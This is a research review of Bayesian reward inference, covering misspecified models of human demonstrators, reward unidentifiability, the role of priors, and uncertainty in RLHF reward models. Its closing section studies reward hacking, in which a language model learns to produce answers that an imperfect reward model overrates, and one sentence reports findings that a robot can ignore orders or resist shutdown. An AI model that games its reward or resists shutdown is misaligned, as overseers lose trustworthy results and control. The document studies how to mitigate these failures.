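*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a worst case. In its example, a demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula with one exception. If θ is below 0.001, numbers in one extremely narrow band are a billion times as likely as the formula predicts. If the band is a trillionth wide,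 the demonstrator still picks a number in it only about once in a thousand choices. But if the learner sees a single choice and it lies in the band, that choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001. A learner that doesn't know about the band may infer a completely different value of θ.

Hong and colleagues proved that problems of this kind exist for every task with continuous actions and every set of demonstrations. They consider them unlikely in practice, because the unusual behaviour has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. They then identified a condition that rules such cases out. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Under this condition,

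expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the divergence is between the demonstrator's actual policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. A better model of the demonstrator therefore gives a better guarantee.

The strength of the guarantee depends on c. Suppose two actions differ in value by an unknown amount between −5 and 5, and β is 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. At a difference of 5, the curvature falls to 0.0066, so c is 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. A KL divergence of 0.02 would then permit a typical error of about 2.5 in the difference. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

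Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On three small grids, a simulated demonstrator either underestimated how often moves went astray or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in a spacecraft-landing game with demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to play.

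They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these people, then gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to that network. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model came closer to the network. This is evidence that real human errors need not be catastrophic, although the network only approximates the people and combines all ten into one policy.

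The disagreement with Skalse and Abate is mostly about which rewards the learner considers possible. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, only one number was unknown, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the reward couldn't contain large rewards and penalties that offset each other. Skalse and Abate (2024) object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, and that parameters that differ only slightly can represent opposite preferences. But they accept that their negative results might not hold for a restricted set of rewards. If the true reward lies in a well-behaved set with probability 95%, and the learner only picks rewards from that set, the guarantee holds with the same probability.

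Neither analysis covers a full posterior. Hong and colleagues study the single best-fitting reward, but they cite two results on Bayesian inference in general. Owhadi and colleagues showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk found that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity. A Bayesian agent's robustness to a wrong model of the demonstrator then depends largely on whether its prior gives little weight to large rewards that nearly cancel.

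### Telling a bias from a preference

An agent might avoid some of these errors by learning the demonstrator's biases along with the reward. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since a planner of this kind can match the new behaviour too.

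The usual response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd ones are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed policy.
- The person is rewarded for exactly the actions they take, and maximises immediate reward.
- The person is penalised for exactly those actions, and minimises immediate reward.

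Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the simplest ones contain little else. A sensible account of human bias needs more information. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Even a sensible explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour has an alternative that is about equally simple, with both the reward and the planner reversed. A demonstrator with reward B and a β of −1 systematically prefers worse actions, so it behaves exactly like one with reward A and a β of 1. If an agent considers both values of β equally likely, its odds between A and B stay at 1 to 1 however much behaviour it observes. If it gives the reversed demonstrator a probability of 10%, the odds for A approach 9 to 1 but never exceed that, because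 the behaviour can't distinguish the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and they give qualitative reasons for this. Their argument about the reversed twin requires weaker assumptions, since almost any programming language can express a minus sign briefly. They conclude that a learner needs some assumptions about rationality that it can't get from observation. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

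*Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner that knows a simulated demonstrator's type of bias with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality with a β of 10. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, using the wrong model reduced accuracy far more than the differences between biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward and can't see a better one further away. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

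Suppose a person walks to a reward worth 1 that is three steps away instead of one six steps away that is worth either 1 or 5. With a γ of 0.9 and a β of 10, the formula makes this choice about 200 million times as likely if the distant reward is worth 1 as if it is worth 5. But if the person looks only four steps ahead, the choice is equally likely in both cases, so a learner that uses the formula is misled by a single walk that should not change its beliefs at all.

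Short records can also make a far-sighted person look irrational. Steinhardt and Evans raise this concern in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for cases where the learner has only short-term data on each person. In the investment example, a record that ended after the first step would show someone giving up 900 for nothing. A learner could wrongly infer that the person likes losing money. The problem would disappear if the learner could observe the person's entire policy.

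Researchers have had more success when they decide in advance what kind of bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work in which Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues obtained more accurate rewards by learning what demonstrators believed about the effects of their actions. By contrast, Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. This fits the theoretical result. Researchers can use data to estimate how strong a known bias is, but they have to decide what counts as a bias.

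### Options the demonstrator didn't have

The Boltzmann formula compares each choice with its alternatives, so the learner must know which alternatives the demonstrator considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

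The delivery robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose it receives a record of a courier who took the short route on a day when the long one was closed. The courier had no choice, so the record contains no evidence about harm. But the robot assumes that both routes were open and that β is 0.1. Its formula gives the courier a 60% chance of taking the short route if the ground is harmless and a 7% chance if it is harmful, so the robot's probability of harm falls from 10% to 1.27%. A cautious robot that looks only at the worst 10% switches to the short route when this probability falls below 1.33%, so it now takes the short route too.

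Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the robot inferred the reward as if they had chosen from a different set of paths. The robot then followed the best policy for its mean estimate of the reward. The table shows how much return the robot lost compared with one that knew the right set, so a negative number means that the error helped. Each row averages 24 cases.

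| Paths the robot assumes | Did the person have the best path? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's paths | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's paths, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's paths, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's paths, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's paths, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The mean loss in the last row is high because in some cases the person picked the better of two poor paths, while the robot believed that every alternative was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot then inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths. The largest loss, 24.7, accounts for half of that row's mean.

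The first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the losses must average to zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. These conditions are restrictive, and individual errors can still be serious even when the average is zero.

In a more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so missed one that avoided lava completely. The robot lost 0.666, although it was less certain about the reward than it would have been with the right set of paths. A wrong likelihood can therefore do harm without making the robot overconfident.

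Freedman and colleagues suggest having the robot assume that the person has a large set of options, since the worst results occurred when the assumed set left out some of the person's real ones. But in the courier example, the assumed set is too large. If the ground is in fact harmful, the example belongs in the fourth row of the table, where the average loss was moderate. Freedman and colleagues also point out that a robot should fall back on safe behaviour if it sees a person do something outside that set. The larger the set, the less often this safeguard will be triggered.

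### Keeping several models of the demonstrator

An agent that isn't sure how people choose can put a probability on each of several models and average their likelihoods. Giving even a small probability to the right alternative makes a large difference. The table shows how strongly the evidence favours one reward over another, first with the original formula alone and then with a 10% probability on an alternative.

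| Evidence | Original formula alone | With a 10% alternative | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical choices, A against B | 22,026 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 | One choice, repeated out of habit |
| Walk to the nearby reward, distant reward 1 against 5 | 200 million to 1 | 8.9 to 1 | The person looks only four steps ahead |
| Courier's trip, harmless against harmful | 8.7 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | The long route was closed |

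Ten identical choices would be extremely surprising from a demonstrator with reward B unless they were a habit, so allowing for habit keeps B plausible. B now has a probability of 19% and accounts for all of the worst 10%, so risk aversion works again. The delivery robot's probability of harm falls only to 2.7%, and the cautious version stays on the long route.

More trips by the courier even make the robot more careful. After ten short trips, the original formula gives a probability of harm of about one in 21 billion. With the alternative included, the probability is back up to 9.5%. If the long route had been open, a courier as careless as the robot assumes would almost certainly have taken it at least once, so the robot concludes that the long route was closed.

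This caution slows learning when the original formula is right. Ten independent choices would then justify odds of 22,026 to 1, but the agent would reach only 4.2 to 1. It could learn faster by watching the demonstrator in situations where a habit and a preference would lead to different actions.

The alternative models also have to be realistic. Suppose the demonstrator repeats a habit nine times but slips once. If the agent's only alternative is perfect repetition, the slip rules it out, and the agent goes back to treating the choices as independent. Nine choices against one then give odds of e⁸, or 2,981 to 1, so the agent is far more confident than it was after ten matching choices. A better alternative would allow for occasional slips. Berk's theorem still applies to the longer list of models, so if none of them is right, enough evidence will make the agent certain of whichever combination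 of reward and model comes closest.

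## What does the prior decide, and what happens when it is wrong?

A better model of the demonstrator can correct many errors, but some uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew exactly how a person chooses and could watch forever, because different reward functions can predict the same behaviour. Demonstrations can't change the relative probabilities of these functions. If the prior gets those relative probabilities wrong, the posterior will too, however many demonstrations the agent sees.

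### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function an observer could never detect. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Four kinds of change matter here:

- *Positive scaling.* Doubling every reward leaves a perfect demonstrator's choices the same.
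- *Potential shaping.* With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 9 for entering a square and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one step later cancel exactly.
- *Redistribution over next states.* If an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability, rewards of +20 and −20 for arriving there have the same average as two rewards of 0.
- *Unreachable places.* Rewards in places that the demonstrator couldn't reach can take any value.

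The general formula for potential shaping is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state, except that it must be 0 where an episode ends. In the example, Φ is 10 on one square and 0 elsewhere.

If the learner knows β, it can infer the scale of the rewards from a Boltzmann demonstrator's mistakes, so only the other three ambiguities remain. It can infer much less from a perfect demonstrator, because any reward function with the same best actions fits the demonstrations. A rejected action could be worse by 0.01 or by 1,000.

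Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much information about the reward is missing from the policy of a demonstrator who balances reward against keeping choices random. On a grid of 64 squares with four actions each, the reward function has 256 numbers. The observed policy provides only 192 independent numbers, because the choice probabilities in each square add up to 1. The other 64 are free. For any choice of long-run values for the squares, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

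### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Scaling, shaping and redistribution don't change which policy is best in the demonstrator's environment, so an agent can safely use any one reward function from the set there.

Shaping can change the choice of a cautious agent that keeps the whole posterior. It changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In the route example, a robot that used the CVaR of return switched to the short route when we added 100 to the return of both routes under the harmful hypothesis. Setting Φ to −100 at the start makes exactly this change, so no demonstration could rule it out. Such a robot therefore depends on the prior even in familiar environments. Shaping doesn't change regret, which is another reason to measure risk by regret.

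The ambiguities matter more when the agent's actions have different effects from the demonstrator's. Suppose the action that led to two squares with equal probability now leads to the first one 80% of the time. Rewards of +20 and −20 then average 12, while two rewards of 0 still average 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, reward functions that fit all the demonstrations can give the action any average reward. This is one reason Skalse and Abate could offer no guarantee for a changed environment.

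The proof requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution can't occur, but shaping becomes a problem. Suppose a left turn leads to a depot, and the learner assigns a reward of 9 to turning left and −10 to leaving the depot. In the original environment these cancel. If roadworks then send the left turn to a different street, the agent still expects 9 for turning left but no longer expects the penalty. If the learner had attached the 9 to arriving at the depot instead, the agent would no longer expect the 9 either.

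### Watching people in more than one environment

Demonstrations from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose an action brings an immediate reward r and a reward v one step later, while the alternative brings nothing. If someone with a γ of 0.9 and a β of 1 takes the action 73% of the time, then r + 0.9v = 1. Both r = 1, v = 0 and r = −8, v = 10 satisfy this equation. A second person has the same rewards and β but a γ of 0.5, and takes the action only 27% of the time, so r + 0.5v = −1. Together, the two equations give r = −3.5 and v = 5.

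Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators with the same reward function are enough to identify it up to an additive constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this and extends it to three demonstrators.

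The environments must also differ enough. In the example, v is the gap between the two right-hand sides divided by the gap between the two discount factors. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one right-hand side changes v by only 0.025, but if they are 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes v by 1. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 takes about 50,000 observed choices. It would be hard to find two people who differ in patience but have identical rewards.

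A single environment can be enough if the task ends after a known number of steps and the reward doesn't change over time. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result. At the last step, the demonstrator has no later choices to plan for, so their choice shows how the immediate rewards for different actions in that state compare. Earlier choices then show how different states compare with each other.

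The reward can still be ambiguous. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move one square at every step, so that it alternates between black and white. Adding the same amount to the reward of every black square doesn't change the robot's behavior, because every path visits black squares at the same times. Letting the robot wait on its starting square removes the ambiguity, as long as the task lasts at least one step longer than the robot needs to reach the furthest square.

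Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. If it can set the transition probabilities freely, the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If it has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time is close to the best strategy. A designer who can build test environments can therefore make the prior matter less, though the learner still won't discover the value of anything missing from all of them.

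### How much can depend on the prior?

When two rewards predict the same behaviour, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, so the demonstrations leave the delivery robot's probability of harm where its designer set it. The mean-reward robot switches routes when that probability passes 13.3%, so priors of 10% and 20% lead to different routes even when the demonstrations are identical.

The table shows the consequences for three priors. The last three columns give the expected loss compared with the better route, each for a different rate at which such ground is actually harmful.

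| Prior probability of harm | Robot takes | Loss if the true rate is 10% | Loss if it is 20% | Loss if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Short route | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | Short route | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 20% | Long route | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the prior is near 13.3%, a small change in it can switch the choice of route, but a wrong choice there matters little because the two routes are almost equally good. A prior that is far from the truth does serious damage. A designer therefore needs only a rough probability of harm, enough to tell whether it is closer to 10% or to 50%.

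### The usual priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for different kinds of problem. With no other information, they recommend an independent uniform prior on each state's reward, between −Rmax and Rmax, where Rmax is the largest reward considered possible. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior. Both peak at zero, but the Laplacian has a sharper peak and gives more probability to extreme values.

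All three priors give unfamiliar ground an average reward of zero, which is a strong assumption even though the priors seem neutral. Suppose the short route returns 10 plus whatever the unfamiliar ground is worth. A robot that maximizes mean reward expects 10 from the short route under all three priors, and takes it. The shape of the prior matters only to a cautious robot. The table compares the three priors, each with a standard deviation of 10.

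| Prior for the unfamiliar ground | Mean | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | −15.6 | −17.1 |
| Gaussian | 0 | −17.5 | −26.7 |
| Laplacian | 0 | −18.5 | −34.7 |

The three priors are similar in the worst 10%, but the Laplacian is twice as pessimistic as the uniform prior in the worst 1%. Designers rarely have evidence about the shape of the extreme tail, so a very cautious robot depends on the part of the prior they know least about.

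A flat prior over all real numbers, which Ramachandran and Amir mention for designers who don't want to choose an Rmax, doesn't work in a problem that never ends. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choices unchanged, so the posterior is also flat in that direction and has no mean.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) also propose a Beta distribution for planning problems, in which most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones. But their formula is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Beta distribution that puts more probability on low rewards would fit their description better.

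### A test of an informed prior

All of these priors treat states separately. Ramachandran and Amir also tested a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards, using adventure games where an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure, and avoids guards and traps. Each state is described by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states count as similar if they differ in one fact. Many facts don't affect the reward at a given moment. For example, once the agent is picking up the treasure, it doesn't matter whether the door is locked.

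They borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H makes high or low rewards more probable overall. With the signs as printed, J must be negative to make similar rewards more probable for neighbours. If J is −1, H is 0 and rewards can only be +1 or −1, two neighbours are e², or about 7.4, times as likely to have equal rewards as opposite ones.

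Ramachandran and Amir filled dungeon games with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, then compared a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards with uniform and Gaussian priors. They report that their prior did significantly better, but show the results only in a chart, which plots the distance between the estimated and true rewards, not the return of the resulting policy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing correctly among rewards that lead to the same behaviour. They also chose the prior to suit the games, so the test doesn't show what happens when similar-looking states have different rewards.

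A prior of this kind lets evidence from one place affect beliefs about another, whereas a prior that treats states independently would ignore any resemblance between them. If the unfamiliar ground looks like gravel that the demonstrator clearly avoided, the ratio of 7.4 gives an 88% probability that it is harmful too. But if the demonstrator often drove over dark tarmac, the same prior would make the robot 88% sure that black ice, which looks similar, was safe.

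### When the prior leaves out the truth

Demonstrations can correct a prior that gives the true reward too low a probability, unless that probability is zero. If the true reward starts at one in a million and each demonstration multiplies its odds by e, it becomes more likely than not after 14 demonstrations. A prior probability of zero stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood. The agent then becomes confident in whichever wrong reward best fits the demonstrations, as it does when its model of the demonstrator is wrong.

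Designers usually give a reward function zero probability by accident, by leaving out a feature. If a robot describes paths only by their length and their distance from obstacles, no weighting of those features can express a dislike of noise. Even a very wide prior over the weights will exclude the true reward function of someone who dislikes noise. Milli et al. and Carey showed that such omissions can make a robot ignore orders or resist shutdown.

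### Detecting a missing feature

A robot can sometimes detect that none of its candidate rewards explains what a person is doing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by inferring the reward together with β, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow it. If one candidate is right, the choices should look fairly reliable under it. If the candidates all leave out a feature the person cares about, the choices may look random under every candidate, which gives a low β for each.

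Suppose a person repeatedly takes one of two paths, and every candidate reward function scores that path one point lower than the other. Each choice has a probability of 0.27 if β = 1 and 0.5 if β = 0, so five choices favour β = 0 over β = 1 by 22 to 1. With β = 0, all reward functions predict the same random behaviour, so the robot learns almost nothing about the reward from these choices and stays close to its prior.

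To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: movement efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights on these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the weight vectors had length 1, because otherwise larger weights could compensate for a lower β.

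| What the participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

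The method worked in the first two rows. Two of the laptop demonstrations went too close to the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1, but the robot still found the right weights.

In the third row, several people moved the cup along a path that kept it away from themselves and also happened to avoid the laptop. From these demonstrations, the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, so with all 12 demonstrations the robot was less confident, though it still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

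The last row shows the opposite mistake. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them. Single demonstrations therefore fit the robot's model poorly, even though it included the right feature.

### Learning less from a push it can't explain

Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Here the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so it uses a simpler estimate:

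β = k / [2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

In this formula, k is the number of joints, u is the push, c is the weight on the person's effort, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features in the same way. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident, with far more effort than that change needed, so β is low. With c at 1 and a squared effort of 10 for u, β is 3.5 if the squared effort for u* is 9, and 0.44 if it is 2.

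Another 12 people each made single corrections to a moving robot arm, and β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The researchers used these results to estimate the probability that the known features explain a push, given its β. A robot using this estimate applies nearly the full update to its reward weights when that probability is high, and hardly changes them when it is low.

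A study with twelve participants then compared this robot, which gave some pushes less weight, with one that weighted every push equally. Participants corrected the height or the angle of the cup, and the robots had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the first robot stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). When it was present, the two robots did about equally well. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes from the first robot, but didn't find it significantly better at completing the task.

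This pattern makes sense, because detecting that a feature is missing doesn't supply it. The robot avoided learning something false about the table, but it didn't learn that the cup should be upright. The setting was also favourable, because the researchers told participants what to correct and calibrated the robot with pushes for which the researchers knew whether the feature was missing.

### When a poor fit goes unnoticed

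A missing feature can be detected only if it visibly affects the behaviour. Detection fails when a known feature happens to explain the same path, as the laptop did. It also becomes harder as the set of candidate rewards grows. A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers can represent a reward that fits almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difficulty that only many varied demonstrations can overcome.

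The designer also can't tell from a low β what is wrong. The person may care about something that the robot can't represent, or may choose in a way that the Boltzmann formula describes badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these two problems, although the first requires new features and the second requires a new model of the demonstrator.

The demonstrations may not reveal the most dangerous omissions. If they took place where there was no lava, a robot without a feature for lava can explain them perfectly. Its high β shows that the known features were sufficient there, but is only weak evidence that the robot is ready for new environments, where other features may matter.

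### Too narrow or too wide

A prior can also be too wide or too narrow even when it includes the true reward. Suppose again that the short route returns 10 plus the value of the unfamiliar ground, and the long route returns 6. The value of the unfamiliar ground has a normal prior with a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Short route, mean | Short route, worst 10% | Cautious robot takes |
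|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.2 | Short route |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 | Long route |
| 50 | 10 | −77.7 | Long route |

With a prior standard deviation of 1, even the cautious robot takes the short route. If the ground is really worth −30, that value is 30 standard deviations from the mean, so the prior gives it almost no probability. Judging routes by a smaller share of their worst returns hardly helps, because the short route's worst 1% still averages 7.3, well above the long route's return.

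With a prior standard deviation of 50, the cautious robot avoids the ground, but it would do so even if the long route returned −70. The wide prior makes it accept almost any known loss to avoid something the demonstrations haven't covered. This is tolerable when a good familiar route exists, as in Lavaland, but not when everything is slightly new.

A prior that is too wide is also easier to notice than one that is too narrow. A robot that refuses to move is an obvious nuisance, and its owner will probably adjust it, whereas a robot with a narrow prior may seem to work well until it meets the harmful ground. This favours erring towards a wide prior where mistakes could be irreversible, as long as the robot has a safe alternative. But widening the prior over existing features doesn't account for missing ones, so a robot can be too cautious about strange floors and still ignore noise completely.

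### What can designers do about a doubtful prior?

Adding features makes it more likely that the candidate rewards include the true one, and simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that extra features do less harm than missing ones. But no list of features is certain to be complete. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps adding features to explain new data may overfit its most recent observations. Each new feature also needs a weight, and if the demonstrations provide little information about that weight, its value comes mainly from the prior.

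A designer could instead learn the prior from related tasks. Suppose the designer has records of 20 other unfamiliar surfaces and starts by treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely. If one of the 20 was harmful, the expected rate is 2/22, or 9.1%, and the mean-reward robot takes the short route. If two were harmful, the expected rate is 3/22, or 13.6%, and the robot takes the long route. Twenty cases are enough to rule out a rate of 50%, which would be a serious one to miss. The records help only if the new surface resembles the old ones, and the designer can't learn from them about a hazard that none of those tasks included.

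When designers can't agree on one prior, the robot can keep several and check whether the choice of route depends on them. If the plausible probabilities of harm run from 5% to 12%, the short route has the higher average return throughout, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If they run from 10% to 20%, the short route could average up to 2 less than the long route, and the long route could average up to 1 less than the short one. The long route then has the smaller possible loss, and the disagreement is a good reason to ask the owner. Someone still has to choose the range, and if it runs from 0% to 100%, the robot is back to planning for the worst case.

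Finally, the robot needs a sensible response when none of the rewards it considers explains a person's correction. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask when it is working with a person, and ignore the correction when it is carrying out a task on its own. Ignoring the correction prevents the robot from learning a false preference, but the robot then keeps doing what the person was trying to change. For example, if someone pushes the robot's arm away from a candle and the robot has no feature for heat, the arm will move back towards the flame.

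## Does the idea work for the reward models that train language models?

The reward models that train language models are neural networks that take a prompt and an answer and output a score. They have no list of features for a designer to check, as one could check a robot arm's list and notice that heat is missing. Developers train a language model to produce answers with high scores, and it tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so developers would benefit from knowing where the scores are unreliable. The most common approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. This helps, but the models often make the same mistakes.

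### From comparisons to a score

People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual model of their choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β fixed at 1. The options are complete answers with no later consequences, so fitting the reward requires no planning. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which produces one best-fitting reward and no measure of uncertainty.

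In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL coefficient τ, which many papers call β, sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so they add up to one. If τ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one answer by 1, the odds of that answer against the others are 22,026 times what they should be. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score.

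Both methods favour overrated answers even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is overrated by 1.77 on average. With 12,500 answers, it is overrated by about 3.9 on average.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the learned reward usually keeps rising during training, while the true quality of the answers rises for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this form of reward hacking overoptimisation.

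### Is an ensemble a posterior?

Coste and colleagues train ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one shared network with three output layers, which needs less computation than separate models, also reduced overoptimisation.

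A Bayesian last layer computes a posterior over the weights of the network's final layer and keeps the other layers fixed. Bayesian REX, which supplied the posterior for PG-BROIL, works in much the same way. Other reward models predict a distribution for each score. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) outputs several quantiles and uses the median as the score and the width of an interval as the uncertainty.

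Like posterior samples, ensemble members are different reward functions that fit the same evidence. But their training doesn't make them appear in proportion to their posterior probability. Their variety comes from random seeds instead of a stated prior, and each member usually gets equal weight, however well it fits. Five members are also too few to represent unlikely rewards, since the worst 10% of such an ensemble is half of one member.

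A last-layer posterior follows Bayes' rule, but it treats the features from the rest of the network as certain. If those features omit something people care about, the posterior can't account for it. Predicted quantiles can mix disagreement among the people who made the comparisons with the model's uncertainty about the reward. Calibrating the intervals helps, but the standard guarantees assume that new answers resemble the calibration data, and training shifts the language model's answers away from those data.

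The lowest score also depends on each member's zero point, which is arbitrary. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. Suppose one member scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. The lowest score is 0 for both answers. If we add 10 to both of the second member's scores, the lowest scores become 1 and 0, so the second member's preference no longer affects the result. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

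### One formula for pessimism

Coste and colleagues tried three ways to combine the ensemble members' scores: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

They imagine an adversary who replaces the reward distribution p for an answer with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays a penalty for departing from p. The effective reward is the lowest possible value of

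E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q ‖ p)

where E_Q is the average under Q. To find this value, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/τ)] and define

Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/τ) / Z

This distribution gives more weight to low rewards. Taking logarithms and substituting for r turns the adversary's objective into

τ KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ log Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, and the effective reward is

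−τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)]

Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score an answer 2, and the other two score it −4. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 5.76. The table shows how the effective reward changes with τ.

| τ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 83% | −1.14 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | −3.20 | −4.96 |

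When τ is very large, the penalty for departing from p keeps the adversary close to p, so the effective reward approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary puts nearly all its weight on the lowest score, so the effective reward approaches that score, −4.

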